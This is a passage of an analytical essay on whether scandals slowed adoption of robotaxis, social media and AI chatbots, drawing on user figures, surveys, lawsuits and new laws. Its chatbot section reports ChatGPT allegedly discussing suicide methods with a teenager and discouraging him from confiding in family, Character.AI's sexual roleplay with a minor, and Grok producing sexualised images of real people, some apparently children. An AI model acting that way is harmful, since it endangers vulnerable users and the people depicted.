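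Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June, its second recall in just over a month. The first concerned flooded roads. The June recall didn't require anyone to return a car, because Waymo owns the fleet and can install new software itself. By June 29, every car capable of driverless operation had the update, which was meant to help it recognise construction zones better and slow down inside them. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway driving on June 25, but Bay Area passengers had to wait until about the end of July.

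Regulators were still letting Waymo expand. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved the company's updated passenger safety plan (CPUC, 2026). Waymo needed the plan for a larger service area that included San Diego and Sacramento (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

The repair did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the DMV's order to November 11, though it became public only on the 17th. The order barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving and called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

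Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, although California's order did not apply in other states and the company said there had been no injuries or collisions. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that five of Waymo's 13 service areas had offered these rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

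The DMV could act so early partly because Waymo needs a permit, which the DMV could restrict without a new law or a trial. It also helped that the failure was easy to see and describe, and that there was video of one incident. The DMV could remove freeway driving and leave the rest of the service alone, which was much less disruptive than closing the company. Sierra Daily News reports that new state regulations go further. Local emergency officials can order self-driving cars out of an area, and a company can lose its permit if its cars don't comply.

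### Did riders or regulators do the damage?

Permits and money explain what happened to these companies better than a loss of passengers does. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber later sold the unit. California removed Cruise's cars three weeks after the crash, which left little time to see whether passengers would leave. GM then had to decide how long to keep funding a taxi company that could not carry passengers. In the 2026 freeway pauses, Waymo and the DMV withdrew a service that many passengers were still willing to use.

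Public anger may still have influenced regulators. The video of the highway patrol incident spread widely, and if a Waymo had later killed a construction worker, the DMV might have faced awkward questions had it done nothing. Investors also consider future customers when they decide whether to keep investing. But regulators can respond to anger from people who would never have taken a robotaxi, so a count of lost customers would not measure this effect.

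The crashes' effect on the industry as a whole is less clear. The number of companies with a California permit to test cars with a human driver has fallen from a high of 58 to 36, according to the California Assembly document. Crashes may have contributed by making investors more cautious, but companies also merged, ran out of money or found the engineering harder than they expected. Cruise's exit left more of the San Francisco market to Waymo. As with Tylenol, competitors could gain the customers that one brand lost, but here the regulator forced those customers to switch.

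Regulators left Tesla's cars on sale after the deaths, so its buyers had the best chance to respond directly, and the company went on to sell far more cars. The Miami verdict went against Tesla, but it came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla sold millions of cars in that time.

### Did the suspensions save lives or cost them?

Sataua reports Waymo's own figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. If those figures apply to the rides that a suspension prevents, a passenger who takes an ordinary taxi instead is about twenty times as likely to be in a crash that seriously injures or kills someone. In that case, a suspension could cause more injuries than it prevents.

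The figures don't establish how safe the cars are on freeways. Waymo has offered passengers freeway rides only since November 2025, with interruptions, so its cars probably drove most of the 270 million miles on other roads. A car can be very safe on average and still be dangerous around roadworks, where a mistake could kill several people on foot. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the company's software and cars keep changing, so old miles are an uncertain guide to the present system. Waymo also did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result.

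Deaths are too rare to compare reliably over 270 million miles. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving over the same distance would lead to about three deaths. One or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison. The injury figures are much more reliable because they are based on far more crashes.

A short suspension probably does little direct harm. If an average Waymo ride covers five miles, half a million rides a week add up to 2.5 million miles. Human drivers covering that distance each week would cause about one death every eight months at the national rate. Even if Waymo prevented all of those deaths, closing the entire service for a month would lead to about an eighth of an additional death on average. California closed only the freeways to Waymo, and many passengers could still take one by a slower route.

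But letting a known fault continue is also dangerous. Unlike human drivers, thousands of Waymos run similar software, so many can make the same mistake, such as missing a closure sign. Seven did so in a single day in May. The first repair had failed, and the DMV could not know that the next car would also avoid hitting the workers, so a narrow restriction was reasonable. The case for suspending Cruise was different and in some ways stronger, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of a crash can't judge whether its cars are safe.

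The more serious argument against suspensions is that they could delay a technology that might save lives. About 40,000 people a year have died on American roads recently. If robotaxis one day did a tenth of the driving and prevented 80% of the deaths on those miles, they would save about 3,200 lives a year, so each year of delay would mean that many more deaths. Such a delay is more likely if people hold companies to a higher standard than human drivers. Reimer himself thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, and experiments on how people judge machine errors offer some evidence on whether the public agrees.

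But those lives are lost only if a suspension delays the whole technology. Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs nine months after Arizona's governor stopped Uber, and its rides multiplied after California stopped Cruise. Without the added caution, Waymo might have grown faster, or a second terrible crash might have shut it down too. The 2026 pause could have a larger effect than the earlier ones because it restricts the industry's leader rather than one of its rivals.

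## Did people leave social media when its harms became known?

In March 2018, British and American newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The data came from a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people had installed. At the time, Facebook let such apps also collect information about users' friends. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might be affected. The Guardian had published an outline of the story in December 2015, when Ted Cruz's campaign was using the firm, but it drew little attention.

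Many Americans said afterwards that they had stepped back from Facebook. In a Pew Research Center survey that began ten weeks after the story broke, 54% of users said that in the past 12 months they had adjusted their privacy settings, 42% that they had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% that they had deleted the app from their phone. Among users aged 18 to 29, 44% said they had deleted the app, according to Privacy International's *Scandals lead US Facebook users to back away*.

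MarTech's *Pew survey finds marked decline in Facebook user engagement since March* contrasted these answers with an earlier Pew survey, in which 74% of users said they visited Facebook daily. But the two surveys asked different questions, and someone who took three weeks off in August could be visiting daily again by January. About nine of the 12 months Pew asked about were also before the scandal. In a 2012 Pew survey, 61% of Facebook users had already said they had taken a break of several weeks at some point.

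As Rappler pointed out, the 2018 survey did not show how many people had quit Facebook entirely. Pew's next survey of social media use, in early 2019, suggests that few had. It found that 69% of American adults used Facebook, compared with 68% just before the scandal, and that 74% of users still visited every day.

### What Facebook's own figures show

Facebook's quarterly reports counted the people who used the site on an average day.

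| Quarter | US and Canada | Europe | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2017 | 185 million | 274 million | 1.37 billion |
| October–December 2017 | 184 million | 277 million | 1.40 billion |
| January–March 2018 | 185 million | 282 million | 1.45 billion |
| April–June 2018 | 185 million | 279 million | 1.47 billion |
| July–September 2018 | 185 million | 278 million | 1.50 billion |
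| October–December 2018 | 186 million | 282 million | 1.52 billion |
| October–December 2019 | 190 million | 294 million | 1.66 billion |

The world total kept growing because of users elsewhere. Digital Trends reported that India, Indonesia and the Philippines drove the growth in mid-2018. In the United States and Canada, growth had stalled before the scandal, and the number of users first fell in late 2017. Facebook had just changed its feed to show fewer viral videos. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day.

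Europe is the only region in the table where daily users fell after the scandal. According to MM+M, it was the first fall there since at least 2009. The number was back to its old level by the end of 2018, but if it had kept growing as it did in the year before the scandal, when Europe gained 15 million daily users, it would have reached about 293 million. The actual figure was roughly 4% lower. A year later the gap was still between 4% and 5%.

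The scandal may not have caused that gap. Facebook's finance chief attributed the fall to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, VentureBeat reported. Facebook had to ask Europeans for new permissions, and some people probably never clicked through. His explanation fits the flat American numbers, since Americans read the same headlines about Cambridge Analytica but had no such law. However, he had an obvious motive to blame a regulation rather than his company's conduct. The story was also bigger in Britain than in most of Europe, so some of the loss could still be British users leaving over the scandal.

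Fortune (2018) concluded that the scandals and the new law were "making a difference". Facebook's shares fell 19% in one day in July 2018 after it forecast slower revenue growth. But its revenue rose by 37% in 2018, to $55.8 billion, and by 27% in 2019. Revenue is a poor measure of use, since a company can show more advertisements to people who visit less, but the growth does show that advertisers as a group kept spending more on Facebook.

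### The Haugen documents

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. LAist says she released thousands of them to the newspaper and to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some described Facebook's research on Instagram, which it owned. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for most of the other problems the study covered, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

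Facebook's daily users then fell worldwide for the first time, from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion in the last quarter of 2021. The company, by then renamed Meta, blamed competition from the video app TikTok. In 2022 its annual revenue also fell for the first time, by 1%. Apple had begun letting iPhone users block the tracking Meta relied on to target advertisements, which Meta expected to cost it about $10 billion that year. The pandemic boom in online advertising was also ending. Nobody can therefore isolate the documents' effect from these totals, and any effect they had didn't last. Facebook had 2.11 billion daily users by the end of 2023, and Meta's revenue reached $201 billion in 2025, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

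These totals were unlikely to show how the people most affected responded. The most damaging documents were about teenage girls on Instagram, while the published figures covered Facebook users of all ages.

### Teenagers stayed online while they worried more

Pew's surveys of Americans aged 13 to 17 come closer.

| Year | Facebook | Instagram | Snapchat | TikTok | Online almost constantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
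| 2014–15 | 71% | 52% | 41% | not asked | 24% |
| 2018 | 51% | 72% | 69% | not asked | 45% |
| 2022 | 32% | 62% | 59% | 67% | 46% |
| 2024 | 32% | 61% | 55% | 63% | 46% |
| 2025 | 31% | 63% | 55% | 68% | 40% |

Teenagers did leave Facebook, but much of the fall came before Cambridge Analytica was widely known, and many of them went to Instagram, which the same company owned. Instagram's share dropped by ten points between 2018 and 2022. The Haugen documents came out in that period, but TikTok also grew from almost nothing to two-thirds of teenagers. Since 2022 Instagram's share has barely moved. The share of teenagers who are online almost constantly fell from 46% to 40%. This is the best hint in the table that they are using these services less, but it is only one year's change, and the question was about the whole internet.

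Over the same period, teenagers became much more likely to think that social media is harmful. The share who told Pew that it had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in autumn 2024. Only 14% said in 2024 that it had a mostly negative effect on them personally, up from 9% in 2022. This gap between perceived harm to others and to oneself also appears in Americans' views of AI, and it may help explain why so few teenagers quit. They may also stay because their friends do, which researchers have tested by paying people to leave.

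Some teenagers do act on the worry. In the 2024 survey, 45% said they spent too much time on social media and 44% said they had cut back. But the 2018 answers about Facebook breaks suggest that many people can cut back for a while without much change in how many use a service a year later.

Researchers still disagree about how harmful social media is. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that it is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show an effect on adolescents' health across the whole population. If the harm is small, teenagers were not reckless to stay. But whatever its actual size, belief in the harm was widespread, and that belief did not lead most users to leave.

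### Did people stay but post less?

People might have kept their accounts but stopped sharing their lives in public, moving their conversations to group chats or to posts that vanish after a day. User counts would miss this change. In 2019 the Guardian reported an estimate by Mixpanel, an analytics firm, that likes, shares and posts on Facebook had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018, the month after the Cambridge Analytica story. Meta's figures from an American antitrust case show that by 2025 people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts.

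The change began too early for the scandals to be its main cause. The technology news site The Information reported in 2016 that personal posts on Facebook had fallen by 21% between mid-2014 and mid-2015. Snapchat had made vanishing posts popular before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and other platforms later followed TikTok in filling their feeds with videos by strangers. People now see fewer posts from their friends partly because the companies choose to show them fewer.

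The scandals could have sped up the change, because someone who had just learned that a friend's quiz could leak their data had a good reason to post less. Testing this would require posting records from before and after March 2018 for people who did and didn't follow the news, which Facebook has not published. On present evidence, the scandals probably had a small effect on how people used social media and very little effect on whether they used it. Much of the private messaging moved to WhatsApp and Instagram, so Meta kept the users.

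### How long did the law take?

California's legislature passed a consumer privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story, and the law mentions the firm by name. Campaigners had already gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot, and lawmakers passed the bill to get them to withdraw it. Facebook had stopped funding the campaign against the ballot measure in April, while Zuckerberg was testifying in Congress. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. The GDPR came into force even sooner after the scandal than California passed its law, but Europe had adopted it in 2016.

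Rules to protect children took much longer.

| Binding rule | Earlier disclosure | Start | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's privacy law | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | January 2020 | 1 year 9 months |
| Child-safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act | Haugen documents, September 2021 | July 2025 | 3 years 10 months |
| Australia's minimum age of 16 | Haugen documents, September 2021 | December 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
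| Meta's settlement with American states | Haugen documents, September 2021 | Approved August 2026 | 4 years 11 months |

The disclosures didn't necessarily cause the rules that followed. The British government had already proposed its law in 2019, after the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself, spoke publicly about what she had seen on Instagram. In Australia, the premier who started the push for an age limit said his wife had told him to act after she read Haidt's book. The American settlement, though, can be traced fairly directly to Haugen. The states began investigating in 2021, when she released the documents, and sued in 2023.

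Congress has been slower still. The Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Judges have blocked several state age limits on free speech grounds. Other countries have followed Australia more readily. Denmark's government reached a deal with other parties on a minimum age of 15 in November 2025, and the French National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026.

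### Most Australian children kept using the platforms

Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, and doesn't punish children or parents. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days of the law taking effect, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been duplicates or out of use.

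The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and about three months afterwards (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. If that holds nationally, about 200,000 children no longer had any such account. The share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

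YouTube lost more child accounts than any other platform, but the share of children using it didn't fall significantly, partly because people can watch it without logging in. Use fell significantly only on Snapchat, from 31.5% to 27.9%. Children also reported messaging and playing online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted. A separate study in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still on the platforms three months after the ban (reported in The News International, *Australia's teen social media ban fails, 85% still online*, 2026).

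The survey had no comparison group. The children were about four months older the second time, and older children use social media more, so the true effect may be a little larger than the figures suggest. But some children may have been less willing to admit they had an account once the law barred platforms from giving them one.

Few children had to trick a platform to keep their accounts. The most common reason they gave, at 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) notes that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. Because platforms have barely carried out the law so far, the survey is weak evidence of what a working age limit would do.

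The share of children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, a much larger drop than in use itself. Fewer children thought that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. If children use social media largely because they think everyone else does, this change in perception could matter more in a few years than the accounts lost in the first three months. On the downside, a third of parents whose children had used social media in the past month didn't know about it, up from 23.3%.

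The Australian government responded in June by announcing plans to double the maximum penalties for companies and give the regulator stronger powers to demand evidence (Reuters, *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms*, 2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

### American courts impose limits on Meta

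American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers for families and states therefore argued that the harm came from the products' design, such as endless feeds and constant notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It awarded her $6 million, with 70% to come from Meta and the rest from Google, which owns YouTube. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and Google have appealed.

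In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. In August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, show warnings and restrict AI chatbots. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

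The largest case ended on August 26, about a week into the trial, when Meta settled with 47 states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that a separate deal with Texas brought the total to roughly $18 billion. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, or a little over three days' sales. Meta will owe nearly a third of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and pay as much between them.

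The restrictions could cost Meta more than the payments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing these users like counts, silence their notifications during school hours and at night, and pay for an independent auditor. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour. A judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

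These limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18, which is the step that went wrong in Australia. They also cover only Meta's platforms, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told The Journal that only Congress could make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

The Haugen documents changed what Meta must do mainly by giving state lawyers grounds to investigate what the company knew, rather than by scaring off users. The states could pursue the case even though teenagers kept using Meta's apps, but it took years. A girl who was 13 when the Wall Street Journal published its first article on the documents is now 18, too old for any of the protections in the settlement.

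## Have deaths, scandals and errors slowed the use of AI chatbots?

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play invented characters or imitate celebrities. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer's breakdown was closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued over their children's deaths and self-harm.

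Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November.

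The New York Times covered both deaths at length, the parents testified in the US Senate in September 2025, and the television programme *60 Minutes* reported on Character.AI that December. Many users may still not have heard about the cases, particularly those outside the United States, who make up most of ChatGPT's users.

### ChatGPT kept growing

OpenAI regularly announces the number of weekly ChatGPT users. In the table, the February 2026 figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item based on a Bloomberg report, and the later figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

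| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly growth since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 300 million | – |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 11% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 4% |
| September 2026 | 1 billion | 2% |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 10% |

ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after August 2025, the month of the Raine lawsuit, but the lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason. If ChatGPT had kept growing by 11% a month, it would have had more than 3 billion weekly users by November 2026, so a slowdown was coming anyway. Google's chatbot, Gemini, grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to about 750 million by the end of the year, which suggests people were not turning away from chatbots in general. ChatGPT's growth picked up again in autumn 2026, when the deaths were still in the news.

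Chatbot use could have fallen among the families most likely to worry without noticeably changing these totals. A Pew survey in September and October 2025, just after the Raine lawsuit, found that 64% of American teenagers used AI chatbots. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, at 59%, while 9% used Character.AI. Pew had not asked the same question before, so the survey doesn't show whether some parents had already stopped their children from using chatbots.

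Most users could reasonably have thought that the danger did not apply to them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but they were only 0.15% of its weekly users. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT reduced or increased the danger to those people.

### Did the deaths destroy Character.AI?

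Character.AI did much worse than ChatGPT at gaining users. It had more than 20 million users when Garcia sued in October 2024, and state attorneys general gave the same round number for its monthly users in a court notice two years later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). ChatGPT's audience grew several times over in those two years. If the states' figure was out of date, Character.AI may have shrunk.

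Some of its teenage users had left before the company told them to. After the first lawsuits, the company filtered characters for younger users, restricted romantic conversations, reminded people how long they had spent on the app and gave parents a way to monitor it. Dataconomy (2025) reports that use by under-18s fell noticeably after these changes. This may be because the news frightened parents, because teenagers found the filtered characters boring, or both.

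In October 2025 Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, a lawyer named Jain objected that the age limit did not change the incentives to design such products, which can manipulate adults too.

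The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court, it emphasized its finances more. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs. Another filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), listed high costs first, followed by possible legal liabilities and the involvement of regulators.

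It is hard to say how much of this the deaths caused. Character.AI's founders had left for Google in August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit, in a deal worth a reported $2.7 billion. The company still had millions of users but had lost the people who built its models. Chatbots are expensive to run, and *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was burning a lot of cash even after making the product worse for users. The lawsuits added legal costs and the threat of large damages, and probably made investors harder to find.

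Adults kept access to Character.AI's chatbots through the bankruptcy. In December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, its AI models and its brand with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the platform will keep running. Disney is paying another $20 million, partly for a licence to use some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. Together the bids equal about 5% of the $1 billion valuation investors gave Character.AI in 2023. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because the chat records for sale include those from 2.1 million minors' accounts.

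### New rules for companion chatbots

OpenAI introduced parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. But the teenager has to accept the link and can open a separate account. In January 2026 OpenAI also began estimating which users were under 18, so it could apply stricter settings without relying on the age they gave.

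California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

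The law took effect 14 months after Garcia's lawsuit, whereas Britain's child-safety duties for social media took effect almost four years after the Haugen documents. California's lawmakers could move quickly partly because Senator Steve Padilla had already introduced the bill in January 2025, seven months before the Raine lawsuit. On the day the governor signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

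SB 243 may not change much about how teenagers use chatbots. Its extra protections apply only when a company knows the user is a minor, and age checks have been the main weakness of Australia's social media law. The three-hour reminder also resembles the warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which barely changed how people responded to a flattering chatbot. The right to sue could matter more, because it gives companies a financial reason to fix dangerous chatbot behaviour before someone dies.

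### Grok gained users during its scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

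Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop all users from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

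Apptopia, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to about 18% in January, the month of the worst publicity. Grok was already growing fast and X promotes it heavily, so the scandal may not have caused the increase and could even have limited it. But any loss of users was too small to stop Grok from gaining market share.

Most of the people harmed were not Grok's customers, so they couldn't protect themselves by refusing to use Grok, just as pedestrians can't protect themselves from self-driving cars by refusing to ride in them. The number of users would have been a poor guide to the harm Grok was doing, since the harmful feature could attract users as well as repel them.

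### Leaving ChatGPT for Claude

The clearest case of users leaving a chatbot over a scandal involved a military contract, not an injury. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Defense Department after refusing to let the military use its chatbot, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department had agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic wanted, but many ChatGPT users were furious.

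A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their subscriptions, originally over a large political donation by OpenAI's president. Its Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the military deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app-data firm Sensor Tower, reports that Americans deleted ChatGPT's app almost four times as often on February 28 as the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the country, and on March 2 its American downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

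The 295% rise in deletions could still involve few users, because deleting an app is normally rare. Suppose one user in a thousand deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would make it about four in a thousand. Deletions over the first four days averaged three times their usual level, so in this example the scandal would have led an extra 0.8% of users to delete ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Much of that was probably the normal weekend dip, because Lee puts the number only 2% below the previous week's. Website visits were down 17% on the same comparison. However, the comparison date was a Monday, when more people are at work, so the true loss could be much smaller.

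Claude's daily users in the United States grew by about 27% in three days. Lee says ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude's gain would equal less than half of one percent of ChatGPT's users. Even a small loss of users from ChatGPT could therefore produce a large rise for Claude. Claude had also been climbing the iPhone chart before the dispute, from 124th in late January to the twenties by February 22, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl.

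These figures look much more like people switching chatbots than giving up AI. American downloads of Gemini also rose by 9% during the dispute, although Google had no part in it. If the dispute had put people off chatbots in general, Gemini downloads should have fallen too. But app data can't show whether the same person moved from ChatGPT to Claude, and some people probably installed Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

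Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. A small loss of customers, or the fear of a larger one, may have helped to change what OpenAI did. The campaign had little visible effect on ChatGPT's size. OpenAI had about 59 million paying customers in February, counting individuals and business users, and more than 100 million by December, according to DoNews.

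### Lawyers keep using AI that invents cases

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, an error known as hallucination. In June 2023 a Manhattan judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the story spread around the world. The programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called this naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*).

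Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it held 2,334. The database covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

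Lawyers kept using AI throughout. In a Law360 survey in summer 2026, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms for the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The mistakes persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

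The chance of being caught is small, and so are most of the penalties. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers, so fewer than one in 1,600 would have appeared in the database even if every case were American. In decisions Charlotin lists from late April and early May 2026, courts ordered lawyers to pay between $1,000 and about $17,000, often less than $3,000. A few punishments were harsher. Georgia's Supreme Court, for example, barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

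The number of new cases now seems to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools. If he is right, errors fell mainly because the products improved, while lawyers used them more than ever.

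The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds decisions months after courts issue them. If the quarterly counts cover his whole database, about 940 of its decisions date from before 2026, some 230 more than he had found by the end of 2025. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Hicks also describes errors that are harder to catch, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't make, and these may not appear in a database of court decisions.

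### Developers lost trust and used AI more

Software developers see AI's mistakes in their daily work, and the programming website Stack Overflow surveys tens of thousands of them every year. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) and Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

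| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it | View AI tools favourably |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | over 70% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | not comparable | not comparable | not comparable | 62% |

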